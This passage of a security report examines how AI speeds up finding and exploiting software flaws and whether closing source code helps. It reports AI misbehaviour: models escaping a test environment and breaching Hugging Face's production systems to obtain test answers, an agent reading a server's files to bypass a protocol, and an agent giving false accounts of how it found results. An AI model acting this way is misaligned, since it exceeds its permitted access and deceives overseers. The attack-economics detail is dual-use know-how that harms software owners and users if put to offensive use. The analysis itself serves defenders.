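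GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) estimated that an open-source flaw typically goes undetected for 218 weeks. GitHub thought this was probably an overestimate, because advisories often say only that a flaw affects "version X and earlier", which makes it look as old as the program. Producing a fix then took 4.4 weeks, alerting users to it took ten more, and projects that applied the fix took another week to do so. More than 90% of a typical flaw's life passed before anybody reported it, and AI search can shorten that period.

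| Study | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozment and Schechter | Release of the 1998 baseline | First report or repair | Median of at least 2.6 years |
| Alexopoulos and colleagues | Change that introduced the flaw | Change that completed the repair | Mean of 4.1 years, median of 3.0 |
| *2020 State of the Octoverse* | Earliest version that may be affected | Disclosure | Typically 4.2 years |
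| Ablon and Bogart | First private discovery | Public disclosure | Mean of 6.9 years |

Someone searching an old copy wants to know whether a flaw in it is still in the current code. The way Alexopoulos and colleagues measured how long flaws last comes closest to answering that.

### Ten-year-old flaws in 2026

All of these measurements predate the surge in AI-assisted discovery. Lbath and colleagues went through a decade of entries in CVE, the public catalogue of known flaws, to see what has changed. They counted flaws that were at least ten years old and rated high or critical. People reported 6 to 11 times as many of these per month in July to October 2026 as in 2025, depending on whether the software was the Linux kernel, Windows, an open-source package or some other program with dated releases.

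However, reports of every kind had risen. The catalogue gained 16,949 entries in October 2026, about four times the monthly average for 2025, and most of the increase in reports of old flaws was part of this general rise. Among entries whose age could be determined, the share that were old rose by six to nine percentage points.

The data include ages for most of the kernel flaws but only 2% to 3% of the others, and projects that keep good enough records to date a flaw may not be typical. Few entries name the tool that found the flaw, so we can't tell how much of the rise is due to AI. But the finding does show that many serious flaws remained in code that experts had been reading and testing for a decade or more.

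### Do searchers ever run out of flaws?

Lbath and colleagues, borrowing terms from Bruce Schneier, call flaws *sparse* if a thorough search eventually finds nearly all of them, and *plentiful* if searchers can go on finding them at much the same pace. Some practitioners expect the 2026 surge to end once AI has searched through existing code, which assumes that flaws are sparse. Others reply that fixing bugs one at a time never eliminates them all.

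In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla looked for evidence that software runs out of flaws as people find them, and found none that he trusted. He used ICAT, the forerunner of America's National Vulnerability Database, to count the flaws found in Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0 as each release aged. None of the four counts fell significantly. He then grouped flaws by the year in which they entered the code, from 1997 to 2000, and found a clear decline only for 1999. Even when he pooled all the data in a way he knew exaggerated depletion, half of the flaws took about two and a half years to find. Serious flaws seemed to run out more slowly than minor ones, if at all. He concluded only that his data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery.

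Ozment and Schechter wrote partly in reply. They thought ICAT was unreliable about when a flaw first appeared, so they dated each one from OpenBSD's change records and earlier source code. Reports of baseline flaws fell from 58 in the first half of their study to 28 in the second. Of the seven statistical models they tried, one fitted acceptably. It implied that the expected gap between reports had grown from about 20 to 42 days, and that people had found 67.6% of the baseline flaws by the end, which would leave roughly 40 undiscovered. They counted each batch of related flaws as one flaw, which may exaggerate the decline. Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* They found that both programs became less vulnerable with time, but that today's developers do not necessarily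 write more secure code.

Neither Rescorla's study nor the original OpenBSD study could measure how hard people were looking. A falling rate of reports may mean that flaws are getting scarce or that searchers have lost interest, and a flat rate may hide depletion if more people join the search. Estimates of how many flaws remain also extrapolate from what the tools of the day could find. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw that Anthropic's researchers announced in April 2026 must have entered the code around 1999, during the period that Ozment and Schechter studied. It isn't among their 140 flaws because nobody had reported it.

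Modern fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of malformed inputs until something breaks, offer a partial precedent for AI vulnerability discovery. They came into wide use on open-source code around 2016. Alexopoulos and colleagues reasoned that fuzzers should first turn up a batch of very old flaws and then catch new ones quickly, so average flaw lifetimes would jump and then drop. They found neither change among memory errors in the Linux kernel, the kind of flaw fuzzers are best at finding.

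They also found that the average age of flaws at repair was rising by about 43 days a year. They thought developers were probably adding flaws at least as fast as they removed them, because the distribution of ages stayed exponential. Its shape should have changed if developers had been adding fewer flaws and working through the old ones. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) also reports that flaws are persisting longer in the open-source supply chain. However, Alexopoulos and colleagues noticed that the flaws people fixed were younger than the code around them. In Chromium this gap was widening, so some of the oldest code may be nearly free of flaws.

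Faghani models why a search for flaws might never finish. The number of hidden flaws rises as developers write new code, and falls as searchers find flaws or developers accidentally remove them while rewriting code. The number found each year equals the search speed multiplied by the number still hidden. The paper uses simulations and has no field data.

Suppose a project has 100 hidden flaws, and each year its developers add 24 and searchers find 24. If AI makes the search 16 times as fast, discoveries jump to an annual rate of nearly 400 and the number of hidden flaws falls to about six. Searchers then find 24 a year again, because they can't keep finding flaws faster than developers add them. An attacker would have one-sixteenth as many flaws to look for, but someone who watched only the number of reports would see a surge followed by a return to normal, and might conclude that flaws are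 plentiful and the effort was wasted. If the developers stopped adding code, the number of hidden flaws would eventually fall to zero.

New code doesn't explain Rescorla's flat rates, because he studied single releases that developers had finished writing. The 2026 figures don't yet show whether flaws are sparse. Lbath and colleagues saw no sign of exhaustion in the code they could date, and the number of entries was still rising in October. But both sides would expect a much better tool to find many old flaws at first. If flaws are sparse, reports of old ones should fall first in the most heavily scanned projects.

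### What a frozen copy loses

An archived copy contains only the flaws that were there when it was made. As the owner repairs the running software, the number of those flaws that still work against it can only fall. New flaws enter the software in code that the holder of the copy has never seen.

Suppose a project has 100 hidden flaws when it closes its source, and its developers keep adding about 24 a year, the rate that had kept the total steady. The measured average lifetime of a flaw is 1,501 days. Because the chance of repair doesn't depend on a flaw's age, the original flaws will last another 1,501 days on average after closure, and the share still live after t days is e^(−t/1501). The last two rows assume that the owner's AI search cuts the average lifetime to three months.

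| Average lifetime | Time since closure | Live flaws in the published code | Live flaws in newer code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 years | 1 year | 78 | 22 |
| 4.1 years | 5 years | 30 | 70 |
| 3 months | 1 year | 2 | 6 |
| 3 months | 5 years | 0 | 6 |

If flaws are fixed only as fast as they were before AI, the critics of closure are mostly right for the first year or two, because a copy made on the day of closure still contains about four-fifths of the flaws that are live a year later. After five years, most live flaws are in code that outsiders have never read. That point comes sooner in projects that fix flaws faster. If flaws lasted 2.1 years on average, as they do in Chromium, 62% of the original flaws would be live after one year and 9% after five.

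OpenBSD provides a check on this, although its source was open throughout. The 1998 version contained 58 of the 80 flaws that developers fixed up to version 3.0. It also contained 29 of the 60 that they fixed in the next seven versions, which came out more than three and a half years after it. The old copy remained useful partly because 61% of the lines in OpenBSD were still the same at the end of the study.

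An owner might hope to reach the three-month rows with AI, but that would be hard. In GitHub's 2020 figures, the steps after discovery took about 15 weeks, so an owner who repaired at that speed would take longer than three months even after finding every flaw instantly. A hosted service could come closer because it has no customers to alert.

The owner's tools will also miss some flaws. In AISLE's benchmark, about 12% of the known flaws were missed by all ten cheap models. If the owner's search misses the same share, and those flaws keep disappearing at the old pace, 11 rather than two of the original 100 flaws are still live after a year. Some repairs also fail. Lbath and colleagues cite a study of 4,080 security fixes, about 7% of which did not fully remove the flaw.

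### The NHS and Cal.com copies

Outsiders can hold old code as clones, forks or mirrors. A *clone* is a copy on someone's computer, and it normally contains every earlier version of each file and the developers' notes on each change. A *fork* is a copy under another account on a site such as GitHub, and a *mirror* is a copy that updates itself from the original. Making the original repository private stops mirrors from updating and newcomers from cloning it, but it does not delete existing copies.

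The copies of NHS code therefore stop at about the time each repository closed, and their value now depends on what NHS England has changed since. For a service that a team still maintains, the copy goes out of date in the way the table describes. But the public tracker classed fewer than a third of NHS England's repositories as active. If nobody is changing the code, nobody is fixing its flaws, and an old copy is as useful to an attacker as it was on the day it was made. Since there is no new code to hide, closing such a repository can only stop attackers who have no copy and don't find one. Often this won't matter, because an abandoned prototype with no users isn't worth attacking, but it does matter if a forgotten service still runs the code.

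Cal.com's code is more complicated because the company still publishes Cal.diy. Where Cal.diy and the production service share a component, an attacker can read the current code. For the parts that handle logins and customers' data, which Pumfleet said the company had rewritten, an attacker has at best an older version of the same feature. Anything Cal.com has written only for the commercial service since April 2026 was never public. Outsiders can't tell how much of the service falls into each group. When Cal.com repairs a shared component, publishing the repair in Cal.diy protects the people who run it but points attackers to the flaw, while holding it back leaves those people exposed.

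Even an outdated copy of the source can save an attacker a lot of probing. They can build a working version on their own machines, find a flaw, perfect the attack there, and then try it on the live service once or twice. The owner's logs would show a couple of odd requests instead of thousands. The flaw may already have been fixed, but a failed attempt does the attacker little harm unless the owner notices it.

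Old copies are worth more against software that customers install themselves than against a hosted service like Cal.com's, because many of those who install it keep running old versions. Developers had removed some of BUSBY's flaws from the latest release by rewriting the code, apparently without knowing the flaws were there, but those flaws could still be exploited in earlier releases. Ablon and Bogart suggested that organisations planning attacks consider such flaws, and that defenders examine old versions still in heavy use, for instance in industrial control systems.

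### Searching the same copy again

An old copy can gain value, which the table doesn't account for, because the people who hold it can search it again whenever a better tool comes out. For example, the researcher Andrey Konovalov reported a batch of flaws in the Linux kernel's USB drivers in 2017, after fuzzing them, and another batch in 2019, when he resumed the project. Other researchers then built a new fuzzer that imitates USB devices and found more flaws in versions of the kernel that people had already fuzzed extensively. Alexopoulos and colleagues concluded from cases like this that calling code "already fuzzed" can be misleading.

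A new AI model could do the same to an archived copy. Suppose that the owner has repaired everything current models can find, that 12 of the 100 original flaws remain, and that a new model can find half of those. Most of the flaws an attacker finds in the old copy will be ones the owner repaired long ago. But nearly all of the six that only the new model can find will still exist in the current version, since the owner had no way to find them either. An attacker can identify these six by running the previous model on the same copy and discarding the flaws that both models report.

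The owner can also run the new model on the current code, so each release starts another race to find the remaining flaws. An owner who scans on release day and repairs within two weeks gives the attacker two weeks, while one who scans every January could give the attacker most of a year. Lbath and colleagues advise maintainers who get early access to a restricted model to start with their most exposed code. Code that was once public is also a sensible place to look, since somebody may have kept a copy. The attacker can wait indefinitely with almost no effort and search the copy unseen. For the copy to become worthless, the owner has to win the race with every new generation of models.

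Code that has never been public doesn't have this problem. If outsiders have neither the source nor a binary, they can't search the code in private, even with a better model. A company that keeps a new product private from the start has this protection for all of its code, while Cal.com has it only for what it has written or rewritten out of public view. But a theft like Midnight Blizzard's gives the thieves an up-to-date copy to keep, and the owner may not know they have it.

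## Can AI find flaws without the source code?

Most vendors who keep their source private still ship a binary, and attackers have long worked from that. CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers have used. According to Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026), 46.5% of the catalogue's 1,635 entries come from vendors that release no source code. This doesn't measure how much source code helps attackers, because nobody knows how much effort they put into open and closed products. In 2002 Anderson cited an estimate that it helps by a factor of three to five, but that estimate dates from a time when people did all the code reading.

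### What compiling removes

Compiling a program removes its comments and names, along with most *types*, which tell a reader whether eight bytes are a number or the address of something else. Compilers also rearrange code for speed. They may copy a short function into every place that calls it, or write out the contents of a loop several times.

Reverse engineers, who work out what a binary does, use a *disassembler* to list the processor's instructions. A *decompiler*, such as the free Ghidra or the commercial IDA Pro, then guesses at C-like code that could have produced them. For the invented greeting program with the missing length check, it might print:

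```
undefined1 local_58 [72];
uVar1 = FUN_00101230(param_1);
FUN_00101260(local_58, param_1 + 2, uVar1);
```

The decompiler has invented all the names, so the reader still has to work out what each function does.

Some vendors publish part of this information. Microsoft releases *symbols* for Windows, which are files that list the names of functions, but a lot is still missing. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared how three decompilers rendered the same 3,873 Windows functions. Where code reads memory at a fixed distance from some address, the original source would usually name a field, such as the length of a message. Ghidra supplied a name in 2% of these cases, Binary Ninja in 9% and IDA Pro in 14%.

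Language models can write more readable code from a binary than older decompilers. In *Statistical Analysis of Executability and Program Equivalence in Decompilation* (2026), they scored higher than Ghidra on 318 programs from a router. But readable code can be wrong. In *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*, Liu, Raff and Micinski (2026) tested recovered functions that had passed every existing check and found that 4.9% behaved differently from the original on other inputs, with a rate of 13% for one system. Where an older decompiler leaves a visible gap, a model may invent a type or safety check to fill it, and a known flaw can disappear from the recovered code. Anthropic's researchers allowed for this by having Mythos Preview check its ideas against the original binary.

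### Reading unfamiliar programs

To test how well agents understand a binary, researchers need programs that the models have never seen. For *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) had experts spend more than 5,000 hours writing 19 private programs, averaging about 17,000 lines each. They compiled these in different ways, with and without protection against analysis, to get 262 binaries. Their benchmark, SRE-Bench, has six tasks for each binary, or 1,572 in total. In one group of tasks, the agent gets a program that compresses files into a private format and has to write a decoder for it. In another, it gets a game and has to trigger hidden behaviours that never occur in normal play.

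In the first results, the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed all six tasks on only 31.5% of the binaries, so DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, described the benchmark as "far from solved". Spence and colleagues later added results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which fully solved 149 of the 181 binaries that gave a gradable result (82.3%), at about $13.50 each. Astra refused to work on most of the other 81 on safety grounds.

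OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their models without those safeguards and without a spending limit. Astra then succeeded on 88.0% of attempts and solved 99.2% of binaries at least once in four attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 82.1% and 98.1%. Astra gave both correct and incorrect answers on 69 binaries, and someone without the answer key would have to work out which were correct. This is less of a problem for someone looking for memory flaws, who can run the attack on their own copy of the program and see whether it crashes.

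Stronger models depended less on symbol names. Removing symbols lowered SRE-Bench scores by 50% to 71% for the four weakest models and by 10% to 15% for three stronger ones, but did not lower Astra's. However, SRE-Bench deliberately leaves out flaw-finding, and its programs are small compared with commercial software with millions of lines of code.

### Finding flaws in shipped binaries

In February 2026, agents were still unreliable at finding even deliberately planted flaws in compiled programs. For BinaryAudit, a benchmark described in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) added backdoors to several open-source servers, compiled them and asked agents to find the malicious function. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 49% of the tasks. On clean binaries, models reported problems that didn't exist 28% of the time.

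One backdoor ran any command that arrived in a particular network message. Opus 4.6 found the right function and saw that it ran a command, but concluded that this was a normal feature of the program without checking where the command came from. This was more an error of judgement than of reading, and a model can make the same error when it has the source code.

Lee, Kim and Zhang had better results with natural flaws in commercial software. In *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (2026), they studied 20 Windows components that run with high privileges and accept calls from ordinary programs. They looked for one kind of flaw, in which two calls arrive at almost the same moment and one frees memory that the other is still using. Their agent, SLYP, found all 64 vulnerable functions. OpenAI's Codex found 61 and Anthropic's Claude Code found 49, each with only basic tools for reading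 binaries.

These scores overstate how well the agents did. Lee and colleagues built the list of 64 from flaws that the three agents had reported and some that other researchers had already published, so it leaves out any flaw that everybody missed. They also counted only each agent's best of three runs on each component. But the flaws are real, and the work led to 39 previously unknown vulnerabilities, for which Microsoft paid $203,000 in bounties.

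Tools made the most difference when agents had to prove a flaw. Codex and Claude Code confirmed none of 40 cases when they had no way to run an attack and inspect the crash. With SLYP's full set of tools, agents confirmed between 22 and 27.

The broadest test is DeepBinary, a benchmark by Kim and colleagues. An agent receives one part of the Windows kernel, a disassembler and a debugger, with no internet access and no hint of where to look. It has to submit a program that crashes Windows, and an automated judge reruns the program on fresh machines. Seven models each searched 12 targets, for about $26,000 in total, and reported 248 flaws, counting a flaw once for each model that found it. GPT-6 Sol found 116 of these at $37 each. Across these runs and a second set with different tools, the agents found 146 distinct flaws that still crashed a version of Windows released nine months after the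 one they had searched.

The flaws Microsoft repaired in those nine months give a rough measure of what the agents missed. Kim and colleagues identified 228 repaired flaws that were present in the tested version, and the seven models together had found 58 of them, about a quarter. The agents therefore found many flaws without the source code, but far from all of them. Of the agents' 64 findings in the two most serious classes, 48 concerned flaws that Microsoft repaired during the same period, so Microsoft or people reporting to it were finding those flaws too.

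### The same flaws, with and without source

To measure the advantage of having source code properly, researchers would test one model on the same flaws with the same tools and budget, once with the source and once with only the binary. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. The closest is *Veritas* (Zheng, Jana and colleagues, 2026), which collected 20 flaws from ten open-source projects, all cases where a program reads or writes beyond the end of a piece of memory.

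| Agent | What it could read | Flaws found, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Source | 7 |
| Claude Code with general advice on reviewing C code | Source | 5 |
| Claude Code with advice on this type of flaw | Binary without symbols | 5 |
| Veritas | Binary without symbols | 18 |

Claude Code found seven flaws in the binaries and five in the source, including at least two in the binaries that it missed in the source. The difference could easily be luck. The comparison also favours the binaries in some ways. The agent reading them had advice written for this kind of flaw, and Zheng and colleagues compiled the programs without optimisation, which keeps a binary closer to its source.

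Veritas, the researchers' own system, traces how outside data travels through the binary to each risky memory operation, then asks a model whether that route is safe. It found more than twice as many flaws as any agent reading the source. Its designers built it for this one class of flaw, so it may do worse on others. Still, the result suggests that a good method can matter more than having the source.

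In DeepBinary, GPT-6 Sol found an average of 70 flaws per run across the 12 targets when it had Ghidra and Microsoft's symbols. Without symbols it found 44, and without the disassembler 23. The names that symbols provide therefore made the search about 1.6 times as productive, though the uncertainty range runs from almost no effect to a little over 2 times. Source code includes those names and much more, so its full advantage over a binary without symbols is probably larger.

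A source advantage of about two would fit both results, but neither is precise enough to rule out an advantage of one or four. In the earlier example of a race between an attacker and an owner, lowering the advantage from five to two would raise the closed program's risk from about 10% to 21%, compared with 35% for open code.

### Recognising a program instead of reading it

Some of these scores overstate how well AI analyses unfamiliar software, because the models were trained on public code. A model that recognises a binary as a version of an open-source program can infer roughly what each part does from its training data. Researchers call this *contamination*.

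To measure the effect, Spence and colleagues changed about 200 lines of a widely used public compression program, compiled it in eight ways, and gave the binaries to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Both models solved all eight, in about ten minutes and for $2 to $3 each. On the benchmark's own full-size compression program, written from scratch, GPT-5.6 Sol solved seven of eight at about $31 each, and GPT-5.5 solved three. Size also matters, since both models easily solved a private program of about 1,100 lines.

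BinaryAudit and the Veritas comparison both used public projects, so their models may have recognised the code. Windows is a better test, though a model might still have learned about a flaw from a published fix. Kim and colleagues compared the date of each fix with the end of each model's training, and concluded that the models could have learned about at most 27 of the 248 findings (11%) this way.

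Recognizing known code does help an attacker, though, because proprietary products contain a lot of open-source code. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026), the agent's first step includes identifying the public libraries in a target. It can then check whether known flaws in those versions affect the product. Keeping the product's source secret doesn't protect these parts, because their code is already public.

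Apple publishes the core of its operating systems, XNU, but keeps many drivers closed. Bajaj and colleagues used AI to find flaws in XNU. Apple had already fixed some of them in the shipped version, because the public code lags behind it. They also found a flaw in a closed driver by using decompiled code. In one run they forgot to start the decompiler, and the model still found problems using a basic disassembler.

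A model's ability to recognize code also makes an archived copy of the source more valuable. If a vendor stops publishing the source code of a desktop program, the old source will probably help a model understand the new binary, even if the old version's flaws are long gone.

### Making a binary harder to read

Vendors can respond with *obfuscation*, which changes a binary so that it does the same job but is harder to analyse. It may obscure the order of the instructions, keep code and text encrypted until they are used, or make the program malfunction when someone attaches a debugger.

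In SRE-Bench, heavy protection of this kind cut GPT-5.6 Sol's average from 4.69 tasks out of six to 2.50, and Claude Fable 5.1's from 5.33 to 0.32. GPT-6 Astra's average fell by only 0.10, although each task cost about 1.5 times as much. Budgets seem to explain part of the difference between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, without limits, succeeded fully in 54% of its attempts on unprotected binaries and 50% to 53% on protected ones. Spence and colleagues also tried politely asking AI agents, through notices inserted in the program, not to analyse it. Capable agents ignored the notices, and in one case a notice helped an agent locate the protected code.

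The security company Quarkslab, which develops obfuscation tools, hid pieces of text in a series of binaries and told Claude Code to recover them. The agent copied out the code that decoded the text and ran it, without ever undoing the obfuscation. Recovery took about 45 minutes on average. In one session the agent took "sh2" in a file name to mean a processor from the 1990s and wasted effort looking for code written for it. Sometimes it gave the right answer but a false account of how it had found it. Quarkslab concluded that obfuscation still raises an attacker's costs, though it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

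In *Towards LLM-Resistant Software Protection*, Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues tested three agents on 24 puzzles from hacking contests held in 2025. The agents solved between 14 and 19. They tended to follow decoys, lose track of earlier evidence and persist with plans that weren't working. Removing the decompiler changed the outcome for only four puzzles, three of which became solvable, apparently because the decompiler's output had been misleading. The agents used models from December 2025, and Astra's results suggest that the newest models overcome many of the same defences.

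Obfuscation protects a secret inside the program better than it hides a flaw, because an attacker who can't read the code can still try to crash a private copy. It also hinders outside researchers like Lee and colleagues, who report what they find.

Hiding the source code of software that ships as a binary still makes searching it for flaws more expensive, probably by a factor of around two with the best models and more with weaker ones. Attackers with a few thousand dollars can afford that. The protection is strongest for large, unusual programs with few public components, and weakest for products whose vendors also publish symbols.

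### When the attacker has only requests and replies

Nearly all of these methods fail against a hosted service, because the attacker has no binary to decompile or crash in private. GPT-6 Sol ran 13,283 experiments and caused 431 crashes to find 116 flaws in Windows. Nobody noticed the crashes because they happened on its own copy, but few owners of a hosted service would overlook hundreds of them.

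The attacker usually has a client, such as a phone app or the page in a browser, and agents are good at learning from one. In SRE-Bench's network tasks, the agent receives a client binary and a few partial recordings of its traffic, and has to work out an encrypted protocol well enough to talk to a live server whose code it can't see. Without safeguards or spending limits, GPT-6 Astra fully solved each of the 64 binaries in at least one of four attempts. This supports Discourse's point that a web application reveals a lot about itself. But the agent only had to learn how to talk to the server, which is easier than finding a flaw in it.

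Quarkslab describes an agent that got stuck at this stage. The agent had an Android app that proved its identity to a server, so it recorded the app's traffic and tried sending it again. The protocol was well designed, and the attempt failed because messages expired and a valid message depended on information that only the server had. The agent succeeded only when it noticed that the researchers were running the server on the same computer and read what it needed from the server's files.

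AI agents have also broken into a real service. According to Quarkslab, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that two models had escaped from a test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to their test. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion before anyone knew who was responsible. This is only one case, but it shows that AI can break into a hosted service and that the owner may catch the attack.

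None of these experiments measures how much the source code helps an attacker against a hosted service, and the benefit probably varies a lot with the type of flaw. An agent can find some logic errors in a few requests, so the source would save it little time. A memory error that occurs only after an unusual sequence of events is much harder to find from outside. An attacker can search the open-source parts of a service, such as PHP, in private.

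Hiding the source therefore protects a hosted service better than a shipped binary. It mainly protects the code the owner wrote, and only if the owner monitors the logs and limits how fast strangers can send requests. On this evidence, Cal.com's decision makes more sense than the same decision would for a company that sells desktop software.

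## Are flaws repaired before attackers use them?

Hiding code slows an attacker's search, but the delay helps only if the owner can finish the repair in that time. That depends on three intervals: how long an owner takes to produce a fix after learning of a flaw, how long users take to install it, and how soon attackers exploit the flaw once it is public. The first two add up to the repair time in the race formula.

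### From report to fix

Software owners have had far more flaws to repair in 2026. Lbath and colleagues counted 39,638 new entries in the CVE catalogue from January to October 2025 and 89,749 in the same months of 2026. Issuers rated 46% of entries critical or high in 2025 and 56% between July and October 2026. Six organisations, including GitHub, Oracle and Microsoft, published two thirds of the extra entries.

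So far this has not visibly slowed repairs. The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) passes researchers' findings to vendors and gives them 120 days to fix the flaws. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 of its advisories and found that the median time to release a fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The latest quarter had the highest median of the series, 148 days, but it covers only 28 fixed cases. The yearly medians are all just under ZDI's deadline, which suggests that vendors work to it. A vendor that kept to this pace would miss Anthropic's upcoming 30-day limit for serious flaws by more than two months.

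Some owners fix flaws faster. Google's Chrome team took a median of 50 days to fix flaws reported by outsiders from 2020 to 2023, 44 days in 2025 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. It took 16 to 26 days when the report credited an AI system. Lbath and colleagues do not explain the difference. The reports crediting AI may come with better evidence or concern flaws that are easier to fix.

The median repair times leave out every flaw that nobody has fixed. A project that fixes 50 flaws in 100 days each and ignores another 500 has the same median as one that fixes all 550 in 100 days each. The ZDI sample also contains no flaws credited to AI. The share of reports that ever lead to a fix varies much more than the medians do, depending on how the reports reach the owner.

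| How reports arrive | Programme | Reports | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through a testing service that the project has adopted | OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | 23,907 | 71% |
| Selected reports to outside maintainers | Google's Project Zero, 2019–2021 | 376 | 93% |
| | Google's Big Sleep AI agent | 87 | 94% |
| | FuzzingBrain, an AI system | 62 | 58% |
| Bulk reports to outside maintainers | syzbot, a Linux kernel fuzzer, within 90 days | 8,387 | 26% |
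| | Patch the Planet, run by Trail of Bits | 2,118 | 24% |
| | Anthropic, after review by a security firm | 1,871 | 25% |
| | Anthropic, sent directly | 3,216 | 5% |
| | The AI company XBOW, through a bounty platform | 1,060 | 12% |

Maintainers fixed 58% to 94% of the selected reports but only 5% to 26% of the bulk ones. AI did not create this gap, since syzbot's figures come from 2019 to 2023. Worthless reports don't fully explain it either. Bounty programmes judged 72% of the 886 XBOW reports they had closed to be genuine, yet had fixed only 130 of the 1,060 XBOW sent. But the reports covered different software and different kinds of flaw, and some of Anthropic's were only days old, so we can't tell from the table how much of the gap comes from sending reports in bulk.

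In the oss-security discussion that ROI AI had joined, Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates flaw reports for several large open-source projects, wrote that his projects' processes were "bursting at the seams". Those projects already allowed embargoes of up to 90 days.

A team can absorb more reports until they arrive faster than it can fix them, and after that the backlog grows without limit. Faghani expresses this as a critical speed-up, which is the team's repair capacity divided by the rate at which it currently receives valid reports. If reports rose by a factor of about 2.3, as the CVE total did, a team that had been using 40% of its repair capacity would now use about 90%, and one that had been using 50% would fall further behind every month. The second team's median repair time might still look normal for a while if it kept fixing the newest or easiest reports first.

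AI can also increase repair capacity. According to Lbath and colleagues, maintainers accepted 69% of the patches that one programme proposed, and only 0.53% of the fixes made by OpenAI's repair system for selected partners had to be undone. Evidence about the quality of AI repairs is thinner than evidence about AI discovery of flaws, and much of it comes from the companies that sell the systems.

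### What a fix gives away

The race formula assumes that an attacker searches at a constant speed until the repair is complete. Publishing a fix speeds up the attacker, because the change shows where the flaw was. Even for closed software, tools can pair up the functions in the old and new binaries and list those that differ.

An attacker still has to work out how to reach the flaw and turn it into an attack, which used to take experts weeks. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released the fix. In 2020, the security firm Mandiant published an analysis of 25 flaws, 16 of which took attackers a month or more to exploit.

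*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic researchers, measured how long models took to turn recent fixes into working attacks. Mythos Preview built eight attacks from 18 fixes to the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, the first in under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. In a second test, on 21 fixes to the Windows kernel without source code, it triggered 18 of the flaws within six hours and turned eight into attacks that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine, at about $2,000 each.

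Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. The model triggered 13 of those 14 and took full control through one rated unlikely. Companies that postpone updates for flaws with low ratings are relying on forecasts about human attackers.

These experiments did not reproduce a real attack campaign. The Firefox attacks worked against the JavaScript component outside the full browser, and the Windows attacks assume that the attacker can already run a program on the machine. A criminal would also have to find targets, deliver the attack and avoid detection. For more than half of the fixes, the model failed to build a full attack even in the laboratory. Other Anthropic models built at most two Firefox attacks and no Windows ones, but restricting the strongest model would not prevent all such attacks. Lbath and colleagues report that in October the research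 group Epoch AI used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, to develop attacks on six Firefox releases from information that was public when each came out.

Apart from any effect on finding flaws, closed development keeps outsiders from reading a fix before users can install it. Mozilla develops Firefox in public, and the 18 fixes in the tests were visible for a median of 19 days before ordinary users could install them. Microsoft's fixes reach outsiders only when it ships them, and the owner of a hosted service never has to show anyone the repaired code. An open project can get some of the same benefit by preparing security fixes in private and publishing them with the release, but fewer people then review the fixes. Mozilla has instead shortened the gap by moving its small updates from a monthly schedule to a roughly weekly one.

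Linux developers have tried to fix flaws in public while telling only a closed list of engineers why the fixes are important. In May 2026 this failed for a serious kernel flaw called Dirty Frag. According to *vulnerability embargos are dead* (Jericho, 2026), a researcher saw the change in the public code, as others already had, and published the flaw under a different name before the embargo ended.

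A hint may be enough for attackers to find a flaw. The computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy described a case in August in which his website began receiving requests that tested for a flaw about ten minutes after the fix became public. Willison (2026) took this as a sign that automated systems watch public repositories. Scanners constantly send similar requests to all kinds of websites, so the timing may be partly a coincidence. But Madhavapeddy also showed that his own AI agents could find the flaw when he told them only roughly what it was about. Claude Fable refused the task, so he used DeepSeek V4 Pro. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, concluded that "a mere rumor" is enough for an agent. If so, an embargo has to hide the existence of a flaw as well as its details, which is difficult when dozens of distributors need to prepare for the release.

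Some maintainers hide a security fix among unrelated changes, such as renamed variables and moved code, hoping readers will give up. PentesterLab (2026), a company that teaches people to find flaws, argues that this no longer works because a language model can read two thousand changed lines as readily as twenty. It thinks misleading explanations might still work, and suggests presenting fixes as optimisations or routine cleanup. It reports no test of either claim. Such disguises would also make it harder for honest users to tell which updates are urgent.

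### From fix to installation

An owner that runs its software on its own servers doesn't have to wait for customers to install a fix. The newsletter tl;dr sec summarised a case in which researchers at Wiz found a way for users to run commands on GitHub's servers. GitHub fixed its hosted site within six hours of the report. It also searched its records for traces of such an attack and found none from anyone but the researchers. Customers who run GitHub's product on their own machines had to install an update and check their own logs.

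Other users are much slower. Verizon's annual report on data breaches, cited by Lbath and colleagues, found that in 2025 organisations fully repaired only 26% of the flaws they faced from CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws. In an older study of 8.4 million vulnerable machines, patches reached half of the machines in 27 days for programs that update themselves silently, and in 41 days for programs that needed a person to act.

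These delays mattered less when attackers needed weeks. If a silent update reaches half of all machines in 27 days, and the same share of the remaining machines each day, then 78% have it after 59 days, the time between Microsoft's patch and the WannaCry attack. After 12 hours, only about 1% do. Even well-run fleets take days to update. Xiao and colleagues note that Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for managing companies' updates, typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of the machines, and forces a restart only on day 11.

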